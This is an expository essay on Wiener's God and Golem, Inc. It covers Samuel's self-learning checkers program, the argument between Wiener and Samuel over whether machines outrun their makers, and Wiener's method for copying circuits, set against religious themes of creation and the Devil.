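# Norbert Wiener's God and Golem, Inc. (1964): learning machines, self-copying machines and religion

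## The book, its author and the question it asks

Norbert Wiener's *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) is a book of about 95 pages, subtitled *A Comment on Certain Points where Cybernetics Impinges on Religion*. In it, Wiener, a mathematician, compares machines with some of the central stories of religion. He discusses a computer program that learned to beat its author at checkers, an electrical circuit that can copy the working of another circuit, and automatic devices, especially military ones, that deliver exactly what somebody asked for. He relates these to God's contest with the Devil, the creation of man in God's image, and the old warnings against sorcery. He thought one set of concepts could cover creative activity "from God to the machine". If he was right, what engineers learn about themselves and their machines has some bearing on what religious people believe about a creator and his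 creatures.

### Wiener and cybernetics

Wiener (1894–1964) was a child prodigy, taught largely by his father, a professor of Slavic languages at Harvard. According to *Norbert Wiener*, a memoir by the mathematician Irving Segal (1992) for the National Academy of Sciences, he finished high school at eleven, Tufts College at fourteen and a Harvard doctorate in philosophy at eighteen. He then studied logic with Bertrand Russell at Cambridge, and came away more of a mathematician than a philosopher. From 1919 until his death he worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Segal judged his best mathematics to be a theory of Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid. The Second World War turned him towards applications, beginning with predicting an aircraft's path so that anti-aircraft gunners could aim ahead of it.

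That work and his collaboration with physiologists led to *Cybernetics* (1948), the book that made him famous. Cybernetics, from the Greek for "steersman", was Wiener's name for the study of control and communication in machines and living beings. Its main idea is feedback, which means comparing an action's results with its goal while the action is under way and correcting it accordingly.

A driver steers a car by feedback. When the car drifts a little to the right on a straight road, the driver sees the drift, turns the wheel slightly to the left, and looks again to see whether the car needs more correction. With eyes shut, the driver could keep the car on course for only a few seconds. A thermostat uses the same kind of loop to control a furnace with a thermometer, and the human body uses one to keep its temperature steady. Wiener also used a car to show why it matters whether a person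 or a machine does the steering. He wrote that he would hate to ride on the first trial of an automobile steered by photoelectric devices unless there were a handle by which he could take over.

Segal thought cybernetics was valuable for its breadth, as a guide to invention and experiment, rather than for any hard technical result. He also warned that living and social systems are too complicated for the theory to apply to them as precisely as it does to electrical engineering. His warning is relevant to God and Golem, Inc., which extends the theory to questions about God.

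### From the Yale lectures to the National Book Award

Wiener based the book on a course of lectures he gave at Yale in January 1962 and a seminar he took part in that summer at the international philosophical colloquia at Royaumont, near Paris. The Yale course belonged to the Terry Lectures, which a donor had endowed in 1905 to bring the findings of science and philosophy to bear on religion. Earlier Terry lecturers included Carl Jung, John Dewey and Paul Tillich. MIT's catalogue of the *Norbert Wiener papers* lists Wiener's lectures under the title "Prolegomena to Theology" (prolegomena are preliminary remarks). The book has a different title, but in its first chapter Wiener calls the work an "indispensable prolegomenon" to a study of science and religion. By his own account he completely rewrote and reorganized the material for the book, and he signed the preface at Sandwich, New Hampshire,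 on 30 August 1963.

Wiener died on 18 March 1964 in Stockholm, during a lecture tour of Scandinavia. The book seems to have come out shortly afterwards. J. Michael Crichton called it Wiener's "first posthumous publication" in *Norbert Wiener On Man and His Machine*, a review in the student newspaper the *Harvard Crimson* on 6 May 1964. This is one student's account, and it misdates Wiener's death to "last month", but it fits the rest of the chronology. Wiener had finished the book more than six months before he died, so it was not pieced together from his papers by an editor.

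Minnesota State University Moorhead's *National Book Awards*, a list of winners by year, confirms that *God and Golem, Inc.* won the 1965 award in Science, Philosophy and Religion. The 1965 prizes were for books published in 1964, which is why both years are given for the award. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Saul Bellow, Louis Fischer, Norbert Wiener Given Book Awards* reported the posthumous prize alongside the fiction award for Bellow's *Herzog*, but wrongly dated Wiener's death to August 1963, the month of the preface. The book was translated into Russian (1966), Spanish (1967) and Romanian (1969).

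### Setting omnipotence aside

In much of the first chapter, Wiener argues for making comparisons that respectable people of his day avoided: God with man, man with the lower animals, and living things with machines. He thought people avoided them less out of reverence than because they didn't want to look at unpleasant things. He complained that religion often has something of the closed front parlor of a New England farmhouse, with wax flowers under glass and a harmonium played only at weddings and funerals, and he wanted the spirit of the operating room instead. In his view, a scientist or an honest clergyman should try out forbidden opinions in earnest, even if he rejects them in the end, and the trial is worthless if he has decided beforehand to reject them. Zachary Braiterman, a professor of religion at Syracuse University, saw breaking the taboo on comparing machines with living things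 as the purpose of the whole book in his short appreciation, *Cybernetics (God and Golem)*.

If God knows everything and can do anything, Wiener cannot compare an engineer to God, because no finite amount of skill is any nearer to infinity than any other. He therefore needed to set aside omniscience and omnipotence, and he began with the old skeptic's question of whether God could create a stone too heavy for Him to lift. Either answer means there is something God cannot do, whether that is creating the stone or lifting it.

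Wiener did not think this was merely a play on words. He saw it as one of a family of troubles that come from treating infinity as if it were an ordinary quantity. Take infinity divided by infinity. The expression has no value until somebody specifies how the two infinities arise. Let x and y both grow without limit and look at the ratio x/y:

- if y = x, the ratio stays at 1;
- if y = x², the ratio shrinks towards 0;
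- if y = √x, the ratio itself grows without limit.

Asking how many numbers there are in the class of all numbers leads to a different difficulty. The answer, if it existed, would have to be greater than every number, including itself. Russell, who had taught Wiener, dealt with such paradoxes through his theory of types, which sorts classes into levels and rules out questions that mix the levels. Wiener considered the question about all numbers illegitimate.

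Wiener concluded that omnipotence and omniscience are "merely loose ways of asserting very great power and very great knowledge". He thought people use the words to express reverence, not to make a statement that would survive logical examination.

Wiener's examples justify asking believers to say what they mean by omnipotence, but they do not show that the idea is incoherent. Mathematicians responded to the paradoxes of infinity by working out which statements about it make sense and keeping those, rather than by redefining "infinite" as "very large". Many theologians have done the same with omnipotence, defining it as the power to do whatever can be described without contradiction. "A stone that an all-powerful being cannot lift" is a contradictory description, like "a square circle". On this definition, the heckler's question does not refute omnipotence, and God's power is still unlimited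 in a meaningful sense.

For most of the book, Wiener needs only the weaker claim that a limited case may throw some light on a religious idea, and that it is "disingenuous" to dismiss such a case just because it is limited. This is much easier to accept than the stronger claim, which he needs mainly for the contest between God and the Devil, where God must be able to lose.

### Limited analogies

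Setting aside the absolutes let Wiener describe what religion and cybernetics have in common. He argues that knowledge, power and worship are facts that people can study without first accepting a theology. Knowledge is closely connected to communication and power to control, and cybernetics studies both communication and control. Judging human purposes is closely connected to ethics and to what he calls the normative side of religion, which concerns how people should live. He took situations from religious writing, found similar ones in engineering, and used "limited analogies" between them to "cast a little light" on the religious ones.

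Wiener knew that the religious material would not fit without some forcing. "I am quite conscious of the violence I must use in doing so", he writes, and his excuse is that anatomy, too, exists only because anatomists cut bodies open. That excuse covers damage to the material, but an analogy can also easily add something that was never in the original, which dissection does not do. Wiener guarded against this by keeping his claims small. For instance, he says that nobody should take his self-copying machines too seriously as a model of biological reproduction, and still less as a complete model of divine creation. He claims only that they are not irrelevant to either.

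Wiener names three points at which cybernetics touches religion. The first is machines that learn. Learning seems to belong to living, mostly conscious beings, and Wiener finds it hard to see how a being that never learns could have anything to do with religion. A learning machine also raises the question of whether a maker can play a real game against something he made. The second is machines that reproduce themselves, whose religious counterpart is God making man in His own image. Wiener pairs the two because an individual learns during its life, and a species does something like learning over many generations through natural selection.

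The third point, the coordination of man and machine, differs from the others because it concerns what people ought to do. Its religious counterpart is the large body of legend about magic and its misuse. Wiener's best practical example is the artificial hand, which he had helped to develop. A man who has lost a hand at the wrist still has most of the muscles that used to move it, in his forearm. When he tenses them, they give off small electrical signals. Electrodes pick these up, transistor circuits amplify them, and motors move the artificial fingers. Wiener then adds pressure gauges in the fingertips, wired to vibrators on the skin of the stump, so that the man can feel what he is gripping and adjust his grip. The feedback loop includes both the device and its wearer. Wiener wanted people to study such combinations without prejudice for or against the machine.

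The golem of the title comes from Jewish legend, where it is a figure of clay brought to life by a rabbi. In the best-known version the rabbi is Judah Loew of Prague, who lived in the time of the Emperor Rudolf II. Wiener writes as if Loew himself had claimed the feat, but storytellers attached the legend to him long after his death in 1609. In the single-paragraph last chapter, Wiener calls the machine the modern counterpart of that golem. The publisher's description, which Monoskop's *God and Golem, Inc* reproduces, asks whether we may say "God is to Golem as man is to Machines". This works only in an older sense of the word, in which the golem is Adam before God had finished him. In the Prague story a man makes the golem, so the proportion that fits Wiener's book is that God is to man as man is to the golem. Wiener doesn't explain the "Inc.", but it probably refers to his remark that an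 inventor who could prove his magic useful to a computing-machine company might now cast black spells without the least personal risk.

### The complaint about religion

The *Crimson* reviewer was very probably the later novelist Michael Crichton, who was finishing his degree at Harvard that spring and whose full name was John Michael Crichton. The reviewer found the book "both fascinating and frustrating". One of his two complaints was that the argument is hard to follow, because Wiener jumps between ideas and many of his points are out of reach for readers without advanced mathematics. He was right about the jumping, but most of the book needs no mathematics. The main exception is the chapter on machine copying, where Wiener warns readers of "rough going" and invites them to skip.

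His other complaint was that, "despite his announced intent", Wiener treats religion "only secondarily" and cares mainly about the practical problems of living with machines. The description is accurate. About two of the sixteen pages on learning machines discuss God and the Devil, and religion hardly comes up in the last 25 pages, which deal with artificial limbs, machine translation and the failings of economics.

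But Wiener says in his first sentence that he will not discuss religion and science as a whole, and his subtitle describes the book as a comment on "certain points", so it is unfair to fault him for not writing a theology. A better objection is that he said machines would throw light on religion and tries to show this in the chapters on learning and copying, but when he reaches sorcery he mostly uses the old stories to warn people about machines. Wiener could reply that ethics is part of religion, so the question of who should decide to launch an atomic war is a religious one. Readers who accept that will find religion in most of the book, but others will agree with Crichton about the second half.

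## The checkers program that beat its author

Wiener wanted a definition of learning that would fit a machine as well as a person. He started with a system that turns incoming messages into outgoing ones by some rule. By his definition, the system learns if the rule changes in ways that tend to improve the system's performance, as measured by some criterion of success. The definition requires neither consciousness nor a living body, but it excludes many machines. An ordinary thermostat doesn't learn, for example, because it always corrects a room's temperature by the same rule.

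His example was a checkers program written by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM. The program interested Wiener because it had beaten Samuel, a real case of a maker losing a game to something he had made.

### How the program chose a move

In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel explained why a computer could not work out the whole game. Following every possible path would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of moves, which would take 10²¹ centuries at three choices every billionth of a second. His program, which ran on an IBM 704 computer, looked a few moves ahead and then estimated how good the resulting positions were.

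At each turn the program listed its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on. It normally looked at least three moves ahead and went further when captures were pending, up to a limit of twenty. It then scored the position at the end of each line of play by measuring several features of the board, such as the balance of pieces and each side's freedom to move, multiplying each measurement by a weight, and adding the results.

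Last, it worked backwards from the scores to the present position, assuming that the opponent would always pick the reply worst for the program. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one move allows two replies, leading to positions worth +20 and −7, while another allows replies worth +4 and +3. The program plays the second move, because a sensible opponent would answer the first with the reply worth −7. Programmers call this procedure minimax.

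Wiener describes a simpler machine than Samuel's, with no look-ahead. It gives each legal move a figure of merit, which is a weighted sum of features like Samuel's, and plays the move with the largest figure. The omission matters because Wiener also contrasts these machines with the game theory of the mathematician John von Neumann, in which each player makes the best move on the assumption that the opponent will do the same, right to the end of the game. Wiener says game-playing machines don't work this way, but Samuel's program did for a few moves, and used the weighted sum only where it had to stop looking ahead.

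### How it changed its weights

The weights can change which move looks best. Wiener mentions 10:3:2 and 9:4:4 as possible weightings for command of the board, mobility and number of pieces. The table applies both weightings to two moves with invented feature scores.

| Move | Command | Mobility | Pieces | Total under 10:3:2 | Total under 9:4:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 30 + 3 + 2 = 35 | 27 + 4 + 4 = 35 |
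| B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 20 + 9 + 4 = 33 | 18 + 12 + 8 = 38 |

The machine plays A under the first weighting and B under the second. A machine that keeps one weighting forever has what Wiener calls a rigid chess personality, so a trick that has worked against it once will always work. His learning machine goes back over finished games and changes the weighting to favor configurations that turned up mostly in wins, so an opponent's old tricks stop working.

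Samuel tried two methods, both slightly different from this one. The first was rote learning, in which the program stored the positions it had met, eventually about 53,000, along with their scores. When a later search reached a stored position, the stored score already took account of some moves beyond it, so a search three moves deep could be as useful as one six moves deep.

The second method, which he called generalization, changed the weights during the game. After each move the program compared the score it had given the earlier position with the score that look-ahead now produced. If the newer score was higher, the earlier estimate had been too low, so the program gave more weight to the features that had counted in its favor and less to those that had counted against it. If the newer score was lower, it did the opposite. The look-ahead that Wiener left out therefore also allowed the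 program to learn before the game was over.

The program also learned from the results of whole games. Samuel had it play as two players, Alpha, which kept adjusting its weights, and Beta, which kept its weights fixed during each game. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. When Alpha had lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to move it away from a bad set of weights. Alpha used 16 features at a time from a list of 38 and could replace the ones that seemed to contribute least.

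### How well it played

Samuel reported in his abstract that a computer could learn to play checkers better than the person who wrote the program, in "8 or 10 hours of machine-playing time". The program started with the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features, but not their proper weights.

His detailed results are more uneven than that. The program's play was "extremely poor" in the first seven games of the first test series. Some fairly good amateurs who tried it between games 15 and 21 found it tricky but beatable, and by game 28 it was approaching the level of a "better-than-average player". Samuel called the learning erratic and changed several details. In the next 28 games Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. But its opponent, Beta, used Alpha's older weights, so the score shows improvement more than strength. After 28 games the program still hadn't learned to win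 with two kings against one in a double corner.

Wiener reports that after a day or so of working in, the machine beat Samuel "rather consistently" for a considerable period. He adds that Samuel was by his own statement no checkers expert, and that with a little more instruction and practice he was able to beat the program. Samuel may not have stayed ahead for long. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, a *Fortune* article published that October, Burck (1964) wrote that the program "now consistently beats him". Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, put its eventual level at that of a good county player, far above Samuel's own. But it was not a master, and in 1966 it lost all eight games against Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, who were then contesting the world championship.

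Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, quotes Wiener as making a less careful claim elsewhere, that checkers programs already played better than a master up to the end game. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener says only that the machine plays a reasonably good game and might begin to approach master level with more work. His argument requires only that the program consistently beat its maker for a period of time.

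### God's game with the Devil

Wiener reads the Book of Job and Milton's *Paradise Lost* as games between God and the Devil, played for Job's soul in the first and for the souls of mankind in the second. Orthodox Jews and Christians hold that God made the Devil, so God is playing against his own creature. Denying this would mean believing, as the Manicheans did, in a second, independent power of evil. If God knows everything and can do anything, the Devil has no chance and would be a fool to play, yet tradition makes him a master of subtlety. If the contest is real, God can lose it and is therefore "something less than absolutely omnipotent".

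Wiener, who had already set omnipotence aside, treated the contest between God and the Devil as real. He then had to explain how the Devil could be a serious opponent when all his power comes from God. Samuel's checkers program helps here, because Samuel created it and gave it its rules, yet for a while it beat him.

Samuel's defeats refute the idea that nothing can outplay its own maker. But he lost because he couldn't work out what to do against the program in the time he had, and a God who knows everything could. Wiener partly concedes this when he writes that an omniscient being would find checkers and chess to be games with a complete theory, like tic-tac-toe, and that such games are of no interest. So Samuel's defeats give no evidence that God is limited. They support only the claim that if God is limited, his having made the Devil does not by itself make their game a sham.

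The two religious texts don't give Wiener much support either. In Job, Satan needs God's permission to act, and God sets the limits. At first Satan may take Job's property but not touch his body, and later he may harm the body but must spare Job's life. The uncertainty is whether Job will curse God, and a believer can attribute that to Job's free choice without limiting God's power. Milton's God foresees the fall of man. Wiener also argued that a God who needs thunderbolts to put down a rebellion has only very great strength, not omnipotence, but Milton anticipated this argument. When the Son of God drives the rebel angels out of Heaven, "half his strength he put not forth". Wiener could fairly complain that the poem's war isn't much of a war on those terms, but that wouldn't show that Milton's God could have lost.

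Wiener wrote that the inventor of a game-playing machine takes on the function of "a limited creator". The historian Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, says one implication of the book is that people who made a learning machine "became equivalent to God". That overstates Wiener's claim, because the comparison with God holds only if the creator is limited.

### Samuel's objection

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, had used Samuel's program as evidence that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limitations and escape their full control. Samuel published a refutation in the same journal, *Science*, that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", he wrote, and it has no will. He continued, "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in", in the wording printed by the newsletter Pessimists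 Archive.

In the extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel also argues that any intentions a machine seems to have are either ones the programmer specified in advance or subsidiary ones that follow from these by the programmer's rules. He thought that anyone who denied this had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

The checkers program supports Wiener's point about aims. Samuel decided that having more pieces than the opponent should count as good. He noted that if he had reversed the sign of that term, the program would have played to give its pieces away, and learning could only have made it better at doing so. The comparison with the Devil is also weak here, because Satan rebels against what God wants, whereas the program was doing exactly what Samuel had asked even while it was beating him.

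Wiener grants that the designer has, in one sense, built in all of the machine's unexpected intelligence. But the designer need not have foreseen the habits the machine would pick up. Samuel had difficulty beating his program, and Wiener argues that if he had foreseen all its habits, he "should have no difficulty in defeating his own creation".

This inference is somewhat hasty. Somebody can know exactly how a machine works and still lose to it, as everyone loses to a pocket calculator at long division. Samuel made much the same argument to Burck, saying that the machine won because its memory, accuracy and speed let it finish in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a man years. But that explanation supports most of Wiener's point. If the analysis would take years, nobody can do it during the game, and even the programmer has to wait and see what the machine will do.

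So Samuel was right that the program had no purposes of its own, and Wiener was right that knowing its purpose and its rules was not enough to predict its play. The two claims look opposed because of an ambiguity in the doctrine that, in Michie's words, "you only get out what you put in". "Put in" can mean the rules that somebody wrote or everything that follows from those rules, and the doctrine is plainly true only in the second sense. Michie thought the program's superiority to its author had helped to discredit the cruder versions of the doctrine, which would mean that Samuel's best-known work counted against his best-known sentence.

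Samuel didn't change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly twenty years later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a comment on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and that his fears had turned out to be "largely unjustified". By 1981 computers had done a great deal of good and had not started an atomic war, but Wiener's worst fear was of a single catastrophe, and seventeen years without one is weak evidence about the risk. In the same comment, Samuel recalled that Wiener had been complacent about computers in 1952, partly because he thought, wrongly, that they would always be severely limited in what they could do.

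### Croquet and economics

A checkers program can learn because it is always clear who has won. Wiener argued that a machine can learn to do a job only if there is a clear, objective test of whether it has done the job well. His example of a game with no such test was the croquet match in *Alice in Wonderland*. The balls are hedgehogs that keep unrolling, the mallets are flamingoes, the hoops are soldiers who wander about, and the Queen of Hearts keeps changing the rules and sending players off to be beheaded. In this game "to win has no meaning", so no one can learn a winning policy.

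Samuel had chosen checkers for much the same reason. He wanted an activity with a definite goal, known rules and at least one intermediate measure, such as the number of pieces, that was sure to indicate progress toward the goal. He remarked that many economically important problems lack definite, known rules.

Wiener thought economists had copied the look of physics as it stood in 1850 without asking how to measure the quantities in their equations. Steel production figures, for example, change their meaning whenever somebody invents a new way to make steel or a new material that competes with it. The first aluminum skyscraper would alter all future demand for structural steel. He called precise formulas for such loosely defined quantities "a sham and a waste of time". The rules of the economic game also change in important ways "say, every ten years", which reminded him of the Queen's croquet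 game in *Alice in Wonderland*.

The comparison with croquet runs two problems together. The Queen can change what counts as winning, and then there really is nothing to learn. In business the aim may stay the same for decades, say to make a profit, while the conditions change. A learning machine can cope with that if the conditions change slowly enough. Samuel's program even had a device that would help. For each feature it kept a running figure C, between −1 and +1, for how reliably that feature had pointed the right way, and at move N it updated the figure like this:

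new C = old C + (r − old C)/N

Here r is +1 if the feature had just pointed the right way and −1 if it had not. In an ordinary average, N would keep growing and new evidence would count for less and less. Samuel capped N at 256, so recent moves always kept some influence and the influence of old ones gradually faded.

Wiener has a stronger case on the supply of data. Samuel's games averaged 68 moves, about 20 of which changed the weights, so a series of 28 games gave the program about 560 corrections under fixed rules. Ten years of monthly steel figures come to 120 numbers, and if Wiener is right, they don't all measure the same thing. His contempt for the economists is harder to defend. Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory with von Neumann, had published a book in 1950 on errors in economic statistics. Wiener wrote that "very few" economists saw the problem, which allows for exceptions,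 but he named none.

### The chess forecast

Wiener reports that friends who were reasonably good at chess expected machines to reach the master class within ten to twenty-five years, after which the game would "cease to interest human players". He had given the same range in a December 1959 lecture, which became his *Science* article, but declined to vouch for it there because he was no chess expert. The forecast covers 1969 to 1984 if counted from the lecture, or 1973 to 1988 if counted from the book's preface.

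The first half came true on either count. In 1983 Belle, a chess machine from Bell Laboratories, became the first computer to earn the title of master in the United States. Wiener's forecast was good for its time. Burck reported in 1964 that no chess program played much better than an advanced novice, and that the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon still stood by his 1957 prediction of a computer world champion within ten years. No computer beat a reigning world champion in a match until IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in May 1997. It owed its strength largely to look-ahead, the part of Samuel's method that Wiener had left out, and could examine about 200 million positions a second.

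The second half was wrong, since the website Chess.com passed 100 million members in December 2022, twenty-five years after Kasparov's defeat. Wiener believed that a game loses all interest once somebody has a complete theory of it, but a machine that plays better than people doesn't give anyone a complete theory.

Checkers is a harder test of that belief because it now has a nearly complete theory. Chinook, a program from the University of Alberta, took the man-machine world title in 1994, when the champion Marion Tinsley withdrew because of illness. In 2007 the same group, under Jonathan Schaeffer, proved that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. People still hold checkers tournaments, since no human player can memorize the proof.

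Wiener expected the board game Go to remain a challenge for engineers, and it did for another half century. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. AlphaGo combined look-ahead with learning, partly from games against versions of itself, much as Samuel's Alpha had learned by playing Beta. Millions of people still play Go, but Lee retired in 2019, partly because, he said, there was now an opponent nobody could defeat.

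## A machine that copies another machine

Wiener counted natural selection as a kind of learning by the species, and he reduced Darwin's explanation of it to three facts: offspring resemble their parents, they also differ from them in heritable ways, and most of these differences make survival less likely, while a few make it more likely. Machines could evolve like this only if they could reproduce, and Wiener thought people liked to believe that only living things could reproduce, because the belief flattered them.

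To show otherwise, Wiener offered an existence proof, which establishes that something is possible by giving one example of it. He didn't claim that his method was the only one. The full mathematics is in a chapter he added to *Cybernetics* in 1961.

### Images that work

In the Greek legend, Pygmalion carves a statue of his ideal woman, Galatea, and the gods bring it to life. Wiener called the statue a pictorial image, because it only looked like a woman. He called the living Galatea an operative image, meaning a copy that does what the original does, whether or not it looks like it. A lathe that copies the shape of a wooden gunstock produces a usable gunstock, but only because its function is so simple. A printed circuit is a better example of an operative image, because the press lays down a picture of a circuit in metallic ink and the picture works as the circuit.

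As in his account of learning, Wiener described what a machine does by treating it as a transducer, the engineering term for a device that turns incoming messages into outgoing ones. He needed this description to explain how a machine's behavior could be copied. A message here is any sequence of quantities, such as the changing voltage on a wire, and the output at each moment depends on the input up to that moment. Two machines are operative images of each other if they give the same output for every possible input, even if they work differently inside.

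Engineers can't test a circuit with every possible input, but they don't need to if the circuit is linear, meaning that adding two inputs adds the two outputs. They can feed in a smooth oscillation at one frequency after another and use the results to predict how the circuit will respond to any mixture of frequencies. This method fails for nonlinear circuits. Suppose a circuit squares its input. It returns a² for a voltage a and b² for a voltage b, but it returns a² + b² + 2ab for both together, so testing a and b separately would miss the 2ab term.

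### Random noise as the test

Wiener's solution was to feed in random noise. An electric current consists of separate charged particles that arrive at irregular intervals, so even a steady current has a slight random flutter, known as the shot effect. Engineers usually want to get rid of this noise, but manufacturers also sold generators that produced it on purpose. Over a given period, the noise has some chance, however small, of matching any possible message as closely as anyone likes. Wiener concluded that the statistics of a machine's response to noise are enough to determine how it would respond to any other input.

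He called the machine to be copied a black box, because its inner structure is unknown. The copy consists of many white boxes, which are standard circuits of known structure. The procedure for each white box has four steps:

1. Feed the same noise to the black box and the white box.
2. Multiply their two outputs together at every moment.
3. Average the product over a long time.
4. Use that average as the white box's setting, which is the number that multiplies its output in the finished copy.

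The copy's output is the sum of all the white boxes' outputs, each multiplied by its setting. In theory, the third step requires an average over every possible run of the noise, but a mathematical theorem shows that one endless run gives the same answer with probability 1. The apparatus can convert each average directly into the position of a potentiometer, an adjustable resistor, without anyone setting it by hand.

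Here is a simple example in which the output depends only on the input x at that moment. The noise follows the standard bell curve, so x averages 0, x² averages 1, x³ averages 0 and x⁴ averages 3. The black box, unknown to the experimenter, computes

y = 2x + 3(x² − 1)

and there are two white boxes, A = x and B = (x² − 1)/√2. The averages are:

- y × A: 2 × average of x² + 3 × average of (x³ − x) = 2 + 0 = **2**
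- y × B: (2/√2) × average of (x³ − x) + (3/√2) × average of (x² − 1)² = 0 + (3/√2) × 2 = **3√2**

The second line follows because (x² − 1)² equals x⁴ − 2x² + 1, which averages 3 − 2 + 1 = 2. With these settings, the copy computes 2x + 3√2 × (x² − 1)/√2 = 2x + 3(x² − 1), the same as the original.

The method works because the white boxes are orthogonal and normal. Orthogonal means that the product of any two different boxes' outputs averages zero, so each average measures only one box's share. If the boxes were x and x³ instead, and the black box cubed its input, the average for the x box would be 3, although the right setting for that box is 0. Normal means that each box's squared output averages 1. Without the √2 in B, the average for B would have been 6, twice the right setting.

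Real devices also respond to earlier input, so Wiener summarized the input's past with Laguerre functions, a standard family of curves that fade to zero. Each curve gives one number, found by weighting the past input by the curve and adding it up. The white boxes then apply Hermite polynomials, such as x and x² − 1 in the example, to these numbers and multiply the results together.

The method is also expensive. Combining ten Laguerre numbers in every way up to the third degree requires 286 white boxes, and going up to the fifth degree requires 3,003. Wiener admitted that the multiplying circuits cost more than he would have liked, but thought this didn't matter for proving that copying was possible. More seriously, the method requires the black box to perform "a definite stable operation". Samuel's program kept changing its own rule as it learned, so the method couldn't copy it while it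 was learning.

Engineers and physiologists took up the measuring half of the procedure. In 1965 Wiener's MIT colleague Yuk-Wing Lee and Martin Schetzen published a simpler version, which multiplies the device's output by delayed copies of the noise and needs no Laguerre circuits. In 1972 Panos Marmarelis and Ken-Ichi Naka used random signals to study how nerve cells in the catfish retina process their input. Neuroscientists still use a close relative of the method, presenting a random flicker and averaging what came just before each nerve impulse. These researchers wanted to find out what a system does rather than copy it. They usually stop after the first few terms because the number of terms grows so fast.

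### Heredity without selection

Wiener argued that his machines have both heredity and variation. The white box behaves like the black box it copies but may look nothing like it. The white box can itself be copied, and later copies share its structure as well as its behavior. No copy is perfect, and each copy's errors carry over to the next.

In the example, with 10,000 independent readings of the noise, the average that should be 2 will typically be off by about 0.1. If each generation copies the one before with the same number of readings, the errors accumulate, and after a hundred generations that setting will typically be off by about 1.

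The result is drift rather than evolution, because nothing in the chapter makes a good copy more likely than a bad one to be the next original. Of the three facts in his own account of Darwin, Wiener gave machines heredity and variation but left out selection. An engineer could throw away the bad copies, but someone would have to decide what counts as good. Samuel's program came closer to natural selection, because Beta took over Alpha's weights only after Alpha had won. The variation is also limited, since a copying error can change the settings of the white boxes but can't add a new kind of box.

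The word "reproduce" is also a problem. The black box does not build the white boxes, the noise generator, the multiplier or the averaging circuit. Somebody has to build them beforehand, and the copy does not contain the copying apparatus. A photocopied page passes on its pattern in much the same way, and few people would say it had reproduced itself.

John von Neumann dealt with this problem in the late 1940s. *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem* describes his self-reproducing automaton as having a constructor, which builds whatever an instruction tape describes, a copier, which duplicates the tape, and a controller. If the tape describes all three parts, the constructor builds them and the copier gives the offspring its own tape, so the offspring can repeat the process. An error in the tape passes to later generations, as von Neumann wanted. *From Idea to Reality*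 quotes his requirement that reproduction include "the ability to undergo inheritable mutations". His automaton also needs a supply of ready-made parts, but it assembles them itself, which Wiener's machine doesn't do.

### The biochemists' objection

When Wiener presented his method to philosophers and biochemists, they told him that copying a machine and biological reproduction were entirely different processes and any analogy had to be superficial. They argued that the fine structure of a machine's iron and brass has nothing to do with its work, whereas living matter is organized down to its molecules. They added that living matter multiplies by a template process, in which the two strands of a double spiral separate and each gathers the pieces it needs to rebuild its partner.

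Wiener agreed that the details differ. But he replied that living things are probably not alive below the level of molecules either, and that the fine structure does matter in the newer solid-state devices. He thought other ways to copy a machine, such as one suggested by the physicist Dennis Gabor's work, might be more lifelike than his own. He added that the template couldn't be the full explanation, because something, perhaps some kind of radiation, must carry signals between the gene and the loose pieces around it. He thought it as dangerous to reject an analogy without proof as to assert one on too little evidence.

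Wiener's guess about radiation was wrong. Short-range chemical bonds guide the pieces into place, and enzymes join them together. He also misunderstood some of the chemistry, describing genes as made partly of amino acids, which are the building blocks of proteins.

Wiener did better with his more general idea that a structure can turn into a message and the message back into a structure. He quoted the old joke that a hen is an egg's way of making another egg, and said it was conceivable, though perhaps forever impracticable, to send a human being over a telegraph line. In 2010 a team led by Craig Venter made a bacterium's genome from a sequence stored on a computer and put it into a cell of a related species, which then grew and divided under the new genome's control. The team still needed a living cell to start with. The experiment supports Wiener's claim that we can learn something about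 life by studying messages, but the objectors were right that his circuit explains little about how cells divide.

### In the maker's image

Wiener compared God making man in His image, people having children in theirs, and machines copying machines. He thought that calling all three "part of the same order of phenomena" would upset people as Darwin had. He called human reproduction "the echo or the prototype" of divine creation, without choosing between the two. A machine that copies another machine can't settle whether human reproduction echoes divine creation, as a believer would say, or whether people modeled the story of creation on what they knew about having children, as a skeptic would say.

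The operative image does help with the old question of how people can be in the image of a God who has no body. Rosenfeld, a rabbi and professor of computer science, considered whether a machine could ever count as human under Jewish law. His essay *Religion and the Robot*, from about 1966 for the Orthodox Jewish journal *Tradition*, discusses a story in the Talmud in which the sage Rava makes a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him, gets no answer and returns him to dust. Later authorities said such a creature could not be one of the ten men needed for public prayer, and nearly all gave its lack of intelligence as a reason. None argued that it couldn't be human simply because it had no human parents. Rosenfeld inferred that an artificial man who could hold a conversation "might well have been regarded as human".

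In Wiener's terms, Rava had made a pictorial image of a man that failed as an operative one. Rosenfeld's inference rests partly on what the authorities didn't say. They also applied no such test to people born of human parents, who are human whether or not they can speak. But the inference shows that people can take the question seriously within a religious tradition without treating it as blasphemy. Rosenfeld saw nothing irreligious in the research and ended with the wish "Let us build our golems in the sight of God."

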